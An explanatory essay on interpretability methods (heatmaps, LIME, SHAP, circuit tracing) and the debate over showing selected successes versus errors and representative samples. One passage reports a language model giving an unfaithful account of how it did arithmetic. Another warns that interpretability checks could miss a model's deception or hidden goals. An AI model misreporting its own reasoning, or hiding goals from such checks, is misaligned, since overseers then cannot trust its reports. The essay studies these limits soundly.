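# Explaining Model Failures as Well as Successes in Interpretability Research

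## How explanation methods work and what can fail

Interpretability research, also known as explainable AI, is the study of why machine-learning models produce the outputs they do. Most of these models are neural networks, which perform long chains of arithmetic with numbers, often millions or billions of them, learned from training examples. Nobody can tell why a model produced a particular output just by reading those numbers. Since the early 2010s, researchers have developed many explanation methods that indicate which inputs, concepts, training examples or internal parts led a model to an output.

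Papers on these methods usually show a few examples, such as a correctly diagnosed X-ray with a coloured overlay on the diseased part of the lung. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 3,575 genomics papers and found that most reported only one to three cases in which an explanation matched known biology. Researchers disagree about what such examples can establish. Some accept well-chosen successes as evidence. Others want papers to explain errors and random cases as well. A third group would rather test models directly or build simpler ones than explain complicated ones.

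### What a classifier outputs

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". It computes a score *S* for each class, and a last step called softmax turns the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

*P*(class) = exp(*S* of that class) / sum of exp(*S*) over all classes

A classifier can convert its scores into probabilities, so that scores of 2 for pneumonia and 0 for no pneumonia become 0.88 and 0.12. In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, a classifier gave an abnormality score of 0.9977 to an X-ray of a collapsed lung that all four radiologists had labelled abnormal, and 0.0506 to one that all four had labelled normal. Someone has to choose a threshold, such as 0.5, to turn these scores into a yes or no. A prediction is wrong if it disagrees with the reference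 label, which usually comes from radiologists or their written reports.

Because the threshold is a choice, researchers often evaluate the scores directly, using AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two patients with pneumonia score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy patients score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The ill patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

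AUC is popular in medicine because plain accuracy misleads when a disease is rare. If 10 patients in 100 are ill, a model that calls everyone healthy is right 90% of the time, but its AUC is 0.5 because it gives ill and healthy patients the same score. Neither measure shows which image features produced the scores.

### The main explanation methods

A heatmap, also called a saliency map, is an image overlay that marks the regions an explanation method rates as important. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes one from the gradient of the class score at each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Close to a given image *I*, the score is roughly linear, *S*(*I*) ≈ *w*·*I* + *b*, where *w* holds these gradients. The map shows their absolute values. A single backward pass through the network, the same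 calculation that training uses, computes all the gradients.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), works further inside the network. Each filter in an image network produces a feature map, a grid recording how strongly the filter responded at each place in the image. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every feature map in a late layer and averages each gradient over the grid to get one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. In the networks of the time, the result was a 14-by-14 grid stretched over the picture, so it shows a region but no fine detail. Grad-CAM generalises the older class activation map (CAM), which needs a particular network design and whose values have a direct arithmetic link to the class score.

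*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the model's internals. For an image, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random subsets of them, and records the model's output on each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The patches with the largest weights in the linear model are the explanation. This explanation holds only near that one input, and Ribeiro and colleagues conceded that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even there.

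SHAP divides a model's output among the input features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of flu with no information about a patient, 50% given only a fever, 30% given only a cough, and 80% given both. Adding the fever first raises the risk by 30 points and adding it second raises it by 50, so its average contribution is 40. The cough adds 10 points first or 30 second, for an average of 20. These contributions and the starting 20 add up to 80. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that, among additive explanations, only the Shapley division satisfies three conditions: the contributions sum to the output, absent features get nothing, and a feature's share never falls when a change to the model makes that feature matter more. The number of feature combinations grows exponentially with the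 number of features, so programs usually approximate the values when there are many.

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues presented in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), tests for concepts that a radiologist or a zoologist might use to describe a picture, such as "striped", rather than for pixels or patches. The user collects example images of the concept and some random images, and trains a linear classifier to separate the network's internal responses to the two sets. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents "striped". For each zebra picture, the program checks whether moving the network's internal response slightly in that direction raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which it does. Since any random set of images also yields a direction, Kim and colleagues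 repeated the training, typically 500 times, and kept only concepts whose scores differed reliably from 0.5. TCAV can test only concepts that the user thinks of beforehand.

Training-point ranking traces an output back to the training data. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) estimated, without retraining, how the loss (the error measure that training minimises) on a test case would change if one training example were missing. The estimate combines the gradient of the loss at the training example, the gradient at the test case, and the curvature of the loss, which reflects how strongly the other examples constrain the model's parameters. To check their estimates, they took a handwritten digit that a simple model had misclassified, removed influential training images one at a time, and retrained the model each time. The actual changes in loss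 closely matched the estimates. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses a positive score to mean that removing the training example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and a negative score to mean that removal would raise it.

In recent work on language models, researchers often look for circuits, small subsets of a model's parts that are causally responsible for a behaviour. A language model predicts the next word or word fragment. Its main parts are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process information at each position. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known circuit for this task, a network of 26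 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early model with 144 heads. Researchers usually test a circuit by switching parts off. According to *MechRL* (2026), a circuit is faithful if replacing the activity of everything outside it barely changes the model's prediction.

Newer work uses finer units than heads. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku with a technique from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a "replacement model" that imitates parts of the original with more readable components, called features, and graphed how the features affect one another on a given prompt. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from Dallas to Texas and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. To test the graph, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California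 features in their place, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Passing such tests does not show how much a circuit explains. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models. When they built the circuits from whole heads and MLP blocks, switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task about as much as switching off another task's circuit. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with the other. These circuits mattered for most tasks, but they consisted largely of parts that the models needed regardless of the task.

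### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible if it looks sensible to a human expert, and faithful if it correctly describes what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often conflate the two, although an explanation can be one without being the other.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph of its internal features instead showed one pathway estimating the rough size of the sum and another looking up the last digit from the fact that the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together, the two pathways determined the answer. The model's own explanation is plausible but unfaithful, while the explanation in the graph is less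 intuitive but supported by causal evidence. The same lookup feature was active when the model completed the year in an academic citation, and swapping it for a neighbouring feature changed the year from 1995 to 1998, as expected.

Faithfulness is much harder to measure than plausibility, which researchers can measure easily by asking people. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness at all, since people who already understood the model would need no explanation. To show the danger of relying on human judgement, they described a hypothetical system whose heatmaps mark random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, although no heatmap had anything to do with how the model worked. In a collection of only correct predictions, the heatmaps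 would all look reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg asked that researchers be able to interpret wrong predictions "just the same as correct ones", and that they treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since an explanation simple enough to read always leaves something out.

In practice, researchers rely on indirect tests of faithfulness. In the deletion test, which Zhou and colleagues applied to models of DNA, a program masks the parts of the input that the explanation rates highest, one after another, and records the model's output. If the explanation is faithful, the output should drop quickly. However, part of the drop may occur because a heavily masked input is unlike the model's training data. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on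 different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

### Spurious features and shortcuts

A spurious feature is an input feature that correlates with the label in the data but has no meaningful connection to what the label describes. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hospital tag on a hand X-ray. The tag has no clinical bearing on the patient's age, but if it appears mainly on young children's X-rays, a model that estimates age can get good results from the tag alone. A decision rule based on a spurious feature is called a shortcut. It works on the usual test data, which contain the same correlation, but fails when the correlation no longer holds, for instance at a hospital that tags its images differently.

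Adebayo and colleagues deliberately trained models to depend on a tag by adding it to the training images of children before puberty. To confirm the dependence, they added the tag to untagged images that the model had assigned to other age groups and counted how often its answer switched to "pre-puberty". They treated a model as dependent on the tag if the answer switched more than 85% of the time. Researchers can run this check without an explanation method, but only if they already suspect the tag.

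Shortcuts also arise without anyone planting them. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which is part of the message header. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, nearly always in the atheism class. Adebayo and colleagues cite a medical example, a hip-fracture detector that relied on the type of scanner.

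In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested how well a shortcut could predict pneumonia labels. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Zech and colleagues scored each image from these two hospitals using only the hospital's pneumonia rate and got an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the chance that a random positive image scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. About 91% of the positive images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the negative ones came from NIH, so the rule ranks a random pair correctly with probability 0.91 × 0.80, or 0.73. In another quarter of pairs, both images come from the same hospital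 and tie, which brings the total to about 0.86. Zech and colleagues also trained a neural network to recognise the hospital from the image, and it correctly identified more than 99.9% of the test images from each of the two. A pneumonia model could therefore have used this shortcut, but these results do not show how much any particular model did.

### Three meanings of failure

A prediction can be right or wrong, and the evidence behind it can be relevant or spurious. The table gives an invented chest X-ray for each combination. Pneumonia is common at the hospital in the right-hand column.

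| | Relevant evidence | Spurious evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Right prediction** | The patient has pneumonia. The model responds to the cloudy patch in the lung and outputs "pneumonia". | The patient has pneumonia. The model responds to the hospital's tag and outputs "pneumonia". |
| **Wrong prediction** | The patient has a nodule, a small round spot. The model responds to the spot but outputs "consolidation", the name for lung tissue filled with fluid. | The patient is healthy. The model responds to the hospital's tag and outputs "pneumonia". |

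*A Curriculum Learning Strategy to Enhance the Accuracy of Classification* reports real cases similar to the nodule example. The heatmap highlighted an appropriate area of the chest X-ray, but the model confused nodules with consolidations. Such errors suggest that the model has difficulty telling the two diseases apart, and they give no sign of a shortcut.

The same rule produces the cases in both right-hand cells, and on ordinary test data the upper cell can contain many more of them. For example, a rule could label every Mount Sinai image as pneumonia and every NIH image as clear. Based on Zech and colleagues' counts, it would be right on about 81% of the two hospitals' images without using any medical findings.

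Whether an explanation is faithful is a separate question from how the model behaves, and it arises in each of these cases. If the model uses the tag, a faithful heatmap highlights the tag, which looks wrong, and a heatmap that highlights the lung is unfaithful despite looking right. Different methods can also give different explanations of the same prediction. In *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images*, several methods marked the cloudy area on a pneumonia X-ray, while others put much of their weight on normal anatomy and background.

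"Failure" can therefore mean a wrong prediction, a right answer from the wrong evidence, or an explanation failure, in which the explanation misdescribes what the model used. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) uses "explanation failure" more broadly, for any case where the model is inaccurate, the explanation is unfaithful or does not meet the user's needs, or the user misunderstands it. This usage is reasonable for designers of a finished product, but it gives a mistaken diagnosis and a misleading heatmap the same name, even though either can occur without the other.

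*A deep learning model using chest X-ray for identifying TB and NTM-LD*, on tuberculosis and a related lung infection, shows only correct predictions with plausible heatmaps. In all three of its "representative cases", the model found the lesions and named the right class. A selection like this leaves out wrong predictions, the bottom row of the table. It also leaves out cases where a faithful heatmap reveals a shortcut, because a heatmap centred on a hospital tag does not look plausible. It can still include cases where an unfaithful heatmap hides a shortcut, and readers cannot tell these from sound diagnoses.

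How much a display can reveal depends on how its authors chose the cases. A selected example is one they chose because the model, the explanation or both look good. A representative sample is drawn by a rule fixed before anyone looks at the explanations. The collapsed lung study falls in between because it printed selected heatmaps but took them from both correct and incorrect outputs. In one of the earliest papers on heatmaps, Simonyan and colleagues used randomly selected test images and mapped whichever class the network scored highest. The network's first choice was wrong on 39.7% of the validation images, so a random sample of more than a few images would normally include some mistakes.

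## The case for showing selected successes

Some interpretability researchers defend selected examples by arguing that a young field must discover what happens inside neural networks before it can count how often it happens. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) compared their work to early microscopy. They wrote that microscopes had little scientific use for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The drawings mattered even though Hooke didn't report how many of his samples looked interesting.

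How well this defence works depends on whether an author uses an example to show that something happens at least once, that it usually happens, or that readers can trust the method on a new case. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Neel Nanda (2025) draws a similar distinction between existence proofs, systematic claims and guarantees. Nanda warns researchers against cherry-picking the most compelling examples, but makes an exception for existence proofs because they need only one trustworthy example.

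### One clear case can prove that a mechanism exists

Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku as "existence proofs", concrete evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. In one study, they expected the model to begin a line of verse freely and look for a rhyme only at the end. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". But the graph of its internal features showed that those for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began.

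They then suppressed the "rabbit" features in the original model, and it wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and activated a feature for "green" from another poem. This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break.

If the result is sound, this couplet refutes the claim that language models never choose a rhyme in advance, however many other couplets the researchers tried. To help ensure soundness, Lindsey and colleagues tried to choose their case studies before running the validation experiments, and they labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them. They selected the couplet, but not because the interventions had worked.

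Selection can still mislead when chance alone could produce the pattern. If a coincidence has a 1 in 20 chance of occurring in each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 attempts is over 99%, and a researcher could publish only that attempt. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, reply that some patterns are too detailed for this to be a concern. If a pattern had a one-in-a-billion chance of arising by coincidence, 100 attempts would raise that only to about one in ten million. They argue that Hooke's cells were obviously real "even if he looked at hundreds of other things that were uninteresting".

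Olah and Jermyn add the condition that the structure must come from the network, which matters for heatmaps. They note that some saliency maps look strikingly organised but mostly reflect the structure of the input image. A heatmap that neatly traces the outline of a lung may get its shape from the X-ray, so its neatness alone is not evidence about the network. Researchers need a separate experiment to show that the structure comes from the network.

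*Zoom In* shows how much work it can take to make a single example trustworthy. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1, an image network, detect curves. For example, they generated images that made the neurons respond as strongly as possible, and the images contained curves. They rotated photographs and found that as one neuron stopped responding, the neuron for the next orientation started. They also set the connections of a small circuit by hand, following their account of how the neurons detect curves, and it behaved much like the original. They could not rule out that something else occasionally triggers the neurons.

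Claims about such small circuits are narrow, but other researchers can test them. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its connections. Olah and colleagues were more cautious about their broader proposal that similar features form in many different networks. They had seen curve detectors in several networks, but called their evidence "anecdotal".

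### An ability can be studied only where the model has it

Researchers also select successes because they cannot learn how a model does something from cases where it fails to do it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) examines how several models complete rhyming couplets. Its dataset therefore keeps only the couplets in which the model produced a rhyme, up to 100 per model. In the larger models, the circuits behind these rhymes showed little planning at the start of the second line. Near its end, features that signal the approaching line ending became active and helped the model retrieve the rhyme sound.

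This is a good reason to select cases by their output, but it does not justify selecting them by how neat the explanation looks. A researcher can keep every couplet that rhymes and then draw examples at random from those. The argument also assumes that a correct output demonstrates the ability. A rhyme does, but a correct pneumonia diagnosis may come from recognising the hospital, as Zech and colleagues found with X-ray data. An explanation of a model's correct answers also may not apply to its wrong ones.

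### Clear cases supply hypotheses

Once researchers have a hypothesis about a model, they can often test it with simple tools. Lindsey and colleagues expect that thinking of the hypothesis will often be the hardest step, especially as models become more capable. Olah and Jermyn make the same point by noting that a physicist in the 1800s who tried to explain how the Sun produces energy would have missed nuclear physics entirely. They conclude that a field without settled concepts should first look closely at rich examples, because researchers can use a single summary number to distinguish between a few known hypotheses, but it is unlikely to lead them to a new one.

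Summary numbers can also mislead. Olah and Jermyn recall that a change to how their group trained interpretable features looked promising by such numbers, and the group discovered the mistake only by looking more closely at the features.

The rabbit couplet prompted further tests. One team wrote on Manifund, a website for funding research projects, that Anthropic had provided only "a single piece of evidence" for planning in poetry, and set out to collect quantitative evidence. The criticism was slightly unfair, because Lindsey and colleagues had looked at several poems, though they presented only one in detail.

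Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the more specific idea that models store the coming rhyme at the line break. They used openly available models with up to 70 billion parameters from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. First they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal state. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the final rhyming word much better than probes at later positions in the second line.

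A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Ma and Rui therefore ran each model on a couplet and replaced its internal state at the line break with the state from a couplet with a different rhyme. At the most effective layer, this switched 63% of Gemma-3-27B's completed lines to the other rhyme. It switched almost none in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, which kept relying on the last word of the first line. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%, but the difference between the models is much larger than that uncertainty.

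Gemma-3-27B was the only model Ma and Rui tested that used the information at the line break. The case study had supplied a precise and useful hypothesis, but it did not describe language models in general. *What's the plan?* (2026), however, calls implicit planning "universal" in models with one billion or more parameters. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, since Ma and Rui count information as planning only if it sits at a particular position and changes the output.

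### Examples teach readers, and sometimes doctors

Readers also need examples to understand a method, and a clear example teaches better than a random one. Lindsey and colleagues begin with the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas because its two steps are easy to follow, and they use it to introduce the graphs and interventions used in the rest of their work. They call their diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

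In medicine, an example can also teach readers something about the images themselves. Doctors need the manufacturer's equipment to check or reprogram a pacemaker, but they do not always know which company made it. Howard, Fisher and colleagues (2019), in *Cardiac Rhythm Device Identification Using Neural Networks*, trained a network to identify pacemakers and similar devices on chest X-rays. They used 1,676 images of devices from five manufacturers, sorted into 45 groups of similar-looking models. On 225 images set aside for testing, the network identified the manufacturer 99.6% of the time and the model group 96.4% of the time. Five cardiologists using a published flowchart had a median accuracy of 72.0% for the manufacturer, and the best reached 88.9%.

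Howard and colleagues then made heatmaps with the gradient method that Simonyan and colleagues had introduced. They printed four X-rays, two of the Medtronic Advisa pacemaker and two of the Medtronic AT500, and invited readers to work out which was which. They wrote that most expert cardiologists find this difficult. The heatmaps of the AT500 were brightest around a circuit board component that the Advisa lacks. A reader who knows about this component can easily sort the four X-rays.

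This is about as good as a selected success can get, because readers can check the lesson without trusting the heatmap. The component is visible on the X-ray and distinguishes the two devices, whether or not the network relied on it. Howard and colleagues did not test whether it did, for instance by covering the component and seeing whether the network's answer changed. They also did not measure whether cardiologists identified more devices correctly after seeing the heatmaps. However, they printed all eight images that the network assigned to the wrong model group, along with its three best guesses for each.

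### From one example to a general claim

Selected examples don't show how often a method works. Suppose a method produces a convincing explanation for one prompt in four. A researcher who tries 20 prompts has a 91% chance of getting at least three convincing explanations, which is enough to fill a figure. The figure would look the same if the method worked every time, so readers also need to know how many prompts the researcher tried.

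Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs provided "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample". They suspect that similar mechanisms operate beyond these cases but say they cannot guarantee it. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the replacement model may have had no feature for the planned word. A method's success rate can therefore differ from how often the model uses the mechanism.

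Trusting a method on a new case requires still more evidence, either that the method nearly always works on cases of that kind or that its users can tell when it has failed. Many of the failures that Lindsey and colleagues describe were easy to notice, because the researchers could not satisfactorily explain what the model was doing. But they also warn of failures that would go unnoticed. If someone used their method to check a model for deception or hidden goals, there is "a very significant likelihood" that it would miss the important computation, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that the model was safe.

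The main objection to selected examples is that authors and readers generalize from "this happened once" to "this method works". Both studies that make the best case for selected examples contain sentences that encourage this. Lindsey and colleagues write in their introduction that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" uses several reasoning steps internally, but a few chosen prompts cannot show how often it does so. Howard and colleagues call heatmaps "a useful window into how the neural network is making its decisions", but their pacemaker example shows only that a heatmap once drew attention to a useful component.

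Defenders can reply that authors keep readers from mistaking selected successes for typical results by disclosing how they chose their examples. Lindsey and colleagues state near the beginning of their paper that their method usually doesn't work, so a careful reader has little excuse for assuming that it does. Nanda recommends that authors say how cherry-picked their qualitative evidence is and, ideally, add randomly selected examples.

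But disclosure works only if readers remember it, and Nanda also observes that they rarely remember more than a few sentences of a paper. A caveat in a separate limitations section is unlikely to be among them. Authors can reduce this problem by including the rate in the claim. "We found features for planned words in about half of the poems" is harder to misremember than "the model plans its rhymes" followed by a warning several pages later.

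## The case for explaining failures and representative samples

Critics of selected examples want researchers to explain wrong predictions and randomly drawn cases alongside the successes, in addition to disclosing a success rate. They argue that selected examples reveal little about typical behaviour, that models can be right for the wrong reasons, that errors often reveal whether a model relies on a shortcut or the real signal, and that people need explanations most when the model may be wrong. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) concentrates on unrepresentative examples. Zhou and colleagues add that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of its explanations, and they offer guidelines based on their criticism.

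### Selected examples reveal little about typical behaviour

Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability papers too often assume, without checking, that the method correctly describes the model and that the printed examples are typical. They warn that researchers who inspect pictures by eye may cherry-pick without meaning to, and that a striking picture can make readers feel they understand something even if it is inaccurate.

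Since even a method that usually fails can fill a figure with successes, such a figure barely helps readers tell a bad method from a good one. Suppose one method produces a good-looking heatmap for 10% of images and another does so for 90%. An author looks at 50 heatmaps and prints three good ones. With the worse method, the chance of finding at least three is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹ − 1,225 × 0.1² × 0.9⁴⁸ ≈ 0.89

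where the subtracted terms are the chances of finding exactly none, one and two. With the better method, the chance is almost 1. The figure is therefore only about 1.13 times as likely to come from the better method. A reader who began by thinking the two methods equally probable should now put the better one at 53%. If the author had instead drawn three images at random and all three heatmaps had looked good, the probabilities would be 0.9³ and 0.1³, a ratio of 729 to 1, and the reader could be 99.9% sure.

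This calculation assumes that the heatmaps succeed or fail independently, but similar images may succeed or fail together. If the 50 images formed ten groups of five, and each group succeeded or failed as a whole, the worse method would yield at least three good heatmaps only 65% of the time. The figure would then be somewhat more informative, but an author who looked at 100 such images would raise the chance back to 88%.

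Even a method's best example can be unlike the model's usual inputs. Leavitt and Morcos cite Ferenc Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to random noise, which looks like television static. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal image may produce a plain grey square, because the probability density of noise peaks at its average, which is grey. But real noise images look nothing like grey squares. If an image has 10,000 pixels and each varies independently around grey with a standard deviation of 1, the image's distance from plain grey is nearly always close to 100, the square root of 10,000.

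Researchers often have a second language model write a short description of a feature inside the model they are studying. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), five attempts to describe one feature of the model Apertus-8B produced five different descriptions, including "Biographical information, often including names" and "Specific names, places, or technical terms". Their scores for simulating the feature's activity ranged from −0.47 to 0.53. The description with the best simulation score had the worst detection score, so an author free to choose both the description and the score could make the result look much better than it was. This feature was itself selected as an example, so it shows only that such instability occurs.

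Critics also worry that if a few attractive figures are enough to publish a method, researchers have an incentive to improve its best cases. A hospital that wants to rely on the method needs it to work well on average or in the worst case, which may require different improvements.

Olah and Jermyn give the best answer to this: some patterns are too detailed to be coincidences, however many uninteresting cases the researcher discarded. But their argument only supports claims that something exists, which Leavitt and Morcos consider a weak result in most cases. They describe a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, in a network trained to predict words. When other researchers switched the neuron off, the network's ability to detect sentiment barely changed, so the network hardly needed it.

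Leavitt and Morcos therefore recommend hypotheses about the effects of changing the network. "We should find neurons that respond to curves" is a weak hypothesis. A stronger one is that switching off such neurons will reduce accuracy on round objects, and that the reduction will be largest for the most selective neurons. It also specifies which result would favour a rival account, in which many neurons represent curves jointly. The rabbit couplet experiment meets much of this standard, because the model wrote a different line when Lindsey and colleagues changed the features.

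### Models can be right for the wrong reasons

Zhou and colleagues argue that a model can predict accurately without having learned real biology, because crude properties of DNA can also predict well. For example, GC content, the share of the letters G and C in a stretch of DNA, can help predict where a protein will bind without identifying the binding site, so a model can use it as a shortcut.

In their own audit, one model was 87% accurate for SP1, a protein that binds in GC-rich regions, but the explanations rarely overlapped the known binding sites. This could mean that the model used GC content and the explanations correctly showed it, or that the model used the binding sites and the explanations were wrong. High accuracy cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so researchers need a separate test of whether the explanations are faithful.

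If an author presents a heatmap as evidence that a model has learned biology or medicine, it matters whether the model is only relying on a correlation. This might not matter for some products, where users only want predictions, provided the correlation holds wherever they use the model.

This part of the argument supports explaining random samples of correct predictions more than explaining errors. If a model labels X-rays based only on which hospital they came from and is usually right, an author who explains only its mistakes will leave out most of the cases in which it used the shortcut.

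### Errors can separate a shortcut from the real signal

Errors, by contrast, are useful because they can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. Suppose a hospital tag matches the diagnosis on 950 of 1,000 test X-rays and contradicts it on the other 50. A model that follows the tag and a model that recognises the disease both get the 950 right, but only the model that follows the tag gets the other 50 wrong.

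The main difficulty with the argument is that real models also make mistakes for ordinary reasons, such as poor image quality. Suppose the model that follows the tag also gets 76 of the 950 wrong because the tag is too blurred to read. Only 40% of its 126 errors then come from X-rays where the tag contradicts the diagnosis, and a researcher who examines one error could easily draw the wrong conclusion. But 20 randomly chosen errors would include about eight of the contradictory X-rays, while 20 randomly chosen test images would include about one. Examining errors therefore makes the informative cases much easier to find, though someone still has to notice the tag.

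If the tag matches the diagnosis on every test image, researchers can't detect the shortcut from the model's errors. They then need images from another hospital or images they have altered themselves.

Errors are useful because a pattern in them is evidence that does not depend on the heatmap. A researcher who already knew that the heatmap was faithful would not need them, since a faithful heatmap would highlight the tag even when the prediction is correct. Usually, though, whether the heatmap is faithful is part of what the researcher is trying to find out.

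### Explanations matter most when the model may be wrong

An explanation of a model's diagnosis is usually most useful to a doctor who disagrees with it and has to decide whether to overrule the model. A heatmap might help with that decision if heatmaps for wrong diagnoses look different from heatmaps for right ones. If both look equally convincing, the heatmap may make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive. Readers can't tell whether the two differ if a paper prints heatmaps only for correct diagnoses.

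However, many scientists want explanations because they have an accurate model and hope to learn something new from it, as cardiologists might from the pacemaker heatmaps. They may have little interest in its wrong predictions.

Yet these scientists also need to know how often the explanations fail. Suppose a biologist runs experiments to test whether the DNA that an explanation highlights matters. Confirming ten correct explanations takes about 11 experiments on average if nine in ten explanations are right, but 100 if only one in ten is. Zhou and colleagues warn that unreliable explanations can waste laboratory work in this way. They add that testing only the most confident cases creates survivorship bias, because nobody learns about the failures among the rest. For scientific discovery, the case for explaining errors is weaker, but the case for representative samples is just as strong.

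### What a study would have to report

Zhou and colleagues sort their genomics guidelines by how much effort they take, and want every study that reports explanations to follow the low-effort ones.

| Effort | What researchers should do |
|---|---|
| **Low** | Use at least three explanation methods of different kinds and measure how far they agree. Compare them with random importance scores, and consider shuffled DNA as a further control. Set numerical criteria before looking at the explanations. Report the distribution of results over all test cases, and state how any printed examples were chosen and how typical they are. |
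| **Moderate** | Mask the positions that an explanation rates highly and compare the effect with random masking. Check whether those positions alone preserve the prediction. Repeat the evaluation for confident and uncertain predictions and for different kinds of DNA. |
| **High** | Choose targets for laboratory experiments by random sampling across the whole range of explanation scores. Register the targets in advance, include controls, and report every result. |

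One recommendation is that researchers stop after the low-effort checks if the methods strongly disagree or perform close to random. This is cautious, but it could lead researchers to discard a good method because the others are bad. Agreement doesn't prove that the methods are right either, since several can share a flaw. Comparing each method with random masking is more informative because it tests the methods separately.

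Fixing the rules in advance matters because outsiders can rarely detect selection afterwards. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied explanations that tell people what change would have altered a decision. In one invented example, a model refuses a woman a loan. It would have approved the loan if her gender were different and her income higher, or if she earned slightly more, had a permanent job and were a year older. The lender's rule is to report the explanation that changes the fewest features, which here is the one that reveals the role of gender.

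The lender can hide this by announcing a different rule after seeing the options. If the rule is to report the explanation with the smallest overall change, measured as a distance between rescaled features, the lender would report the one without gender, whose distance is 1.025 compared with 1.044. Both rules are reasonable, so an auditor would have no obvious reason to object. Hinns and colleagues found that cherry-picking often remained hard to detect even when auditors had full access to the procedure, because ordinary variation between explanations often exceeded its effect. They recommend standard procedures and reproducible results over trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

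Random baselines guard against a different mistake, which is attributing a result to what a model has learned when a model with random parameters would produce a similar one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random parameters, which had learned nothing. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal responses to 300 sentences from film reviews could still predict, to some extent, whether each sentence was positive or negative.

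To check whether a method is detecting something that an untrained network lacks, researchers can run the same analysis on the trained model and on, say, 20 randomised copies. If the trained model had no more of the relevant structure than the copies, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, just under 5%, of scoring higher than all of them. A result that passes this test could still be misleading in other ways.

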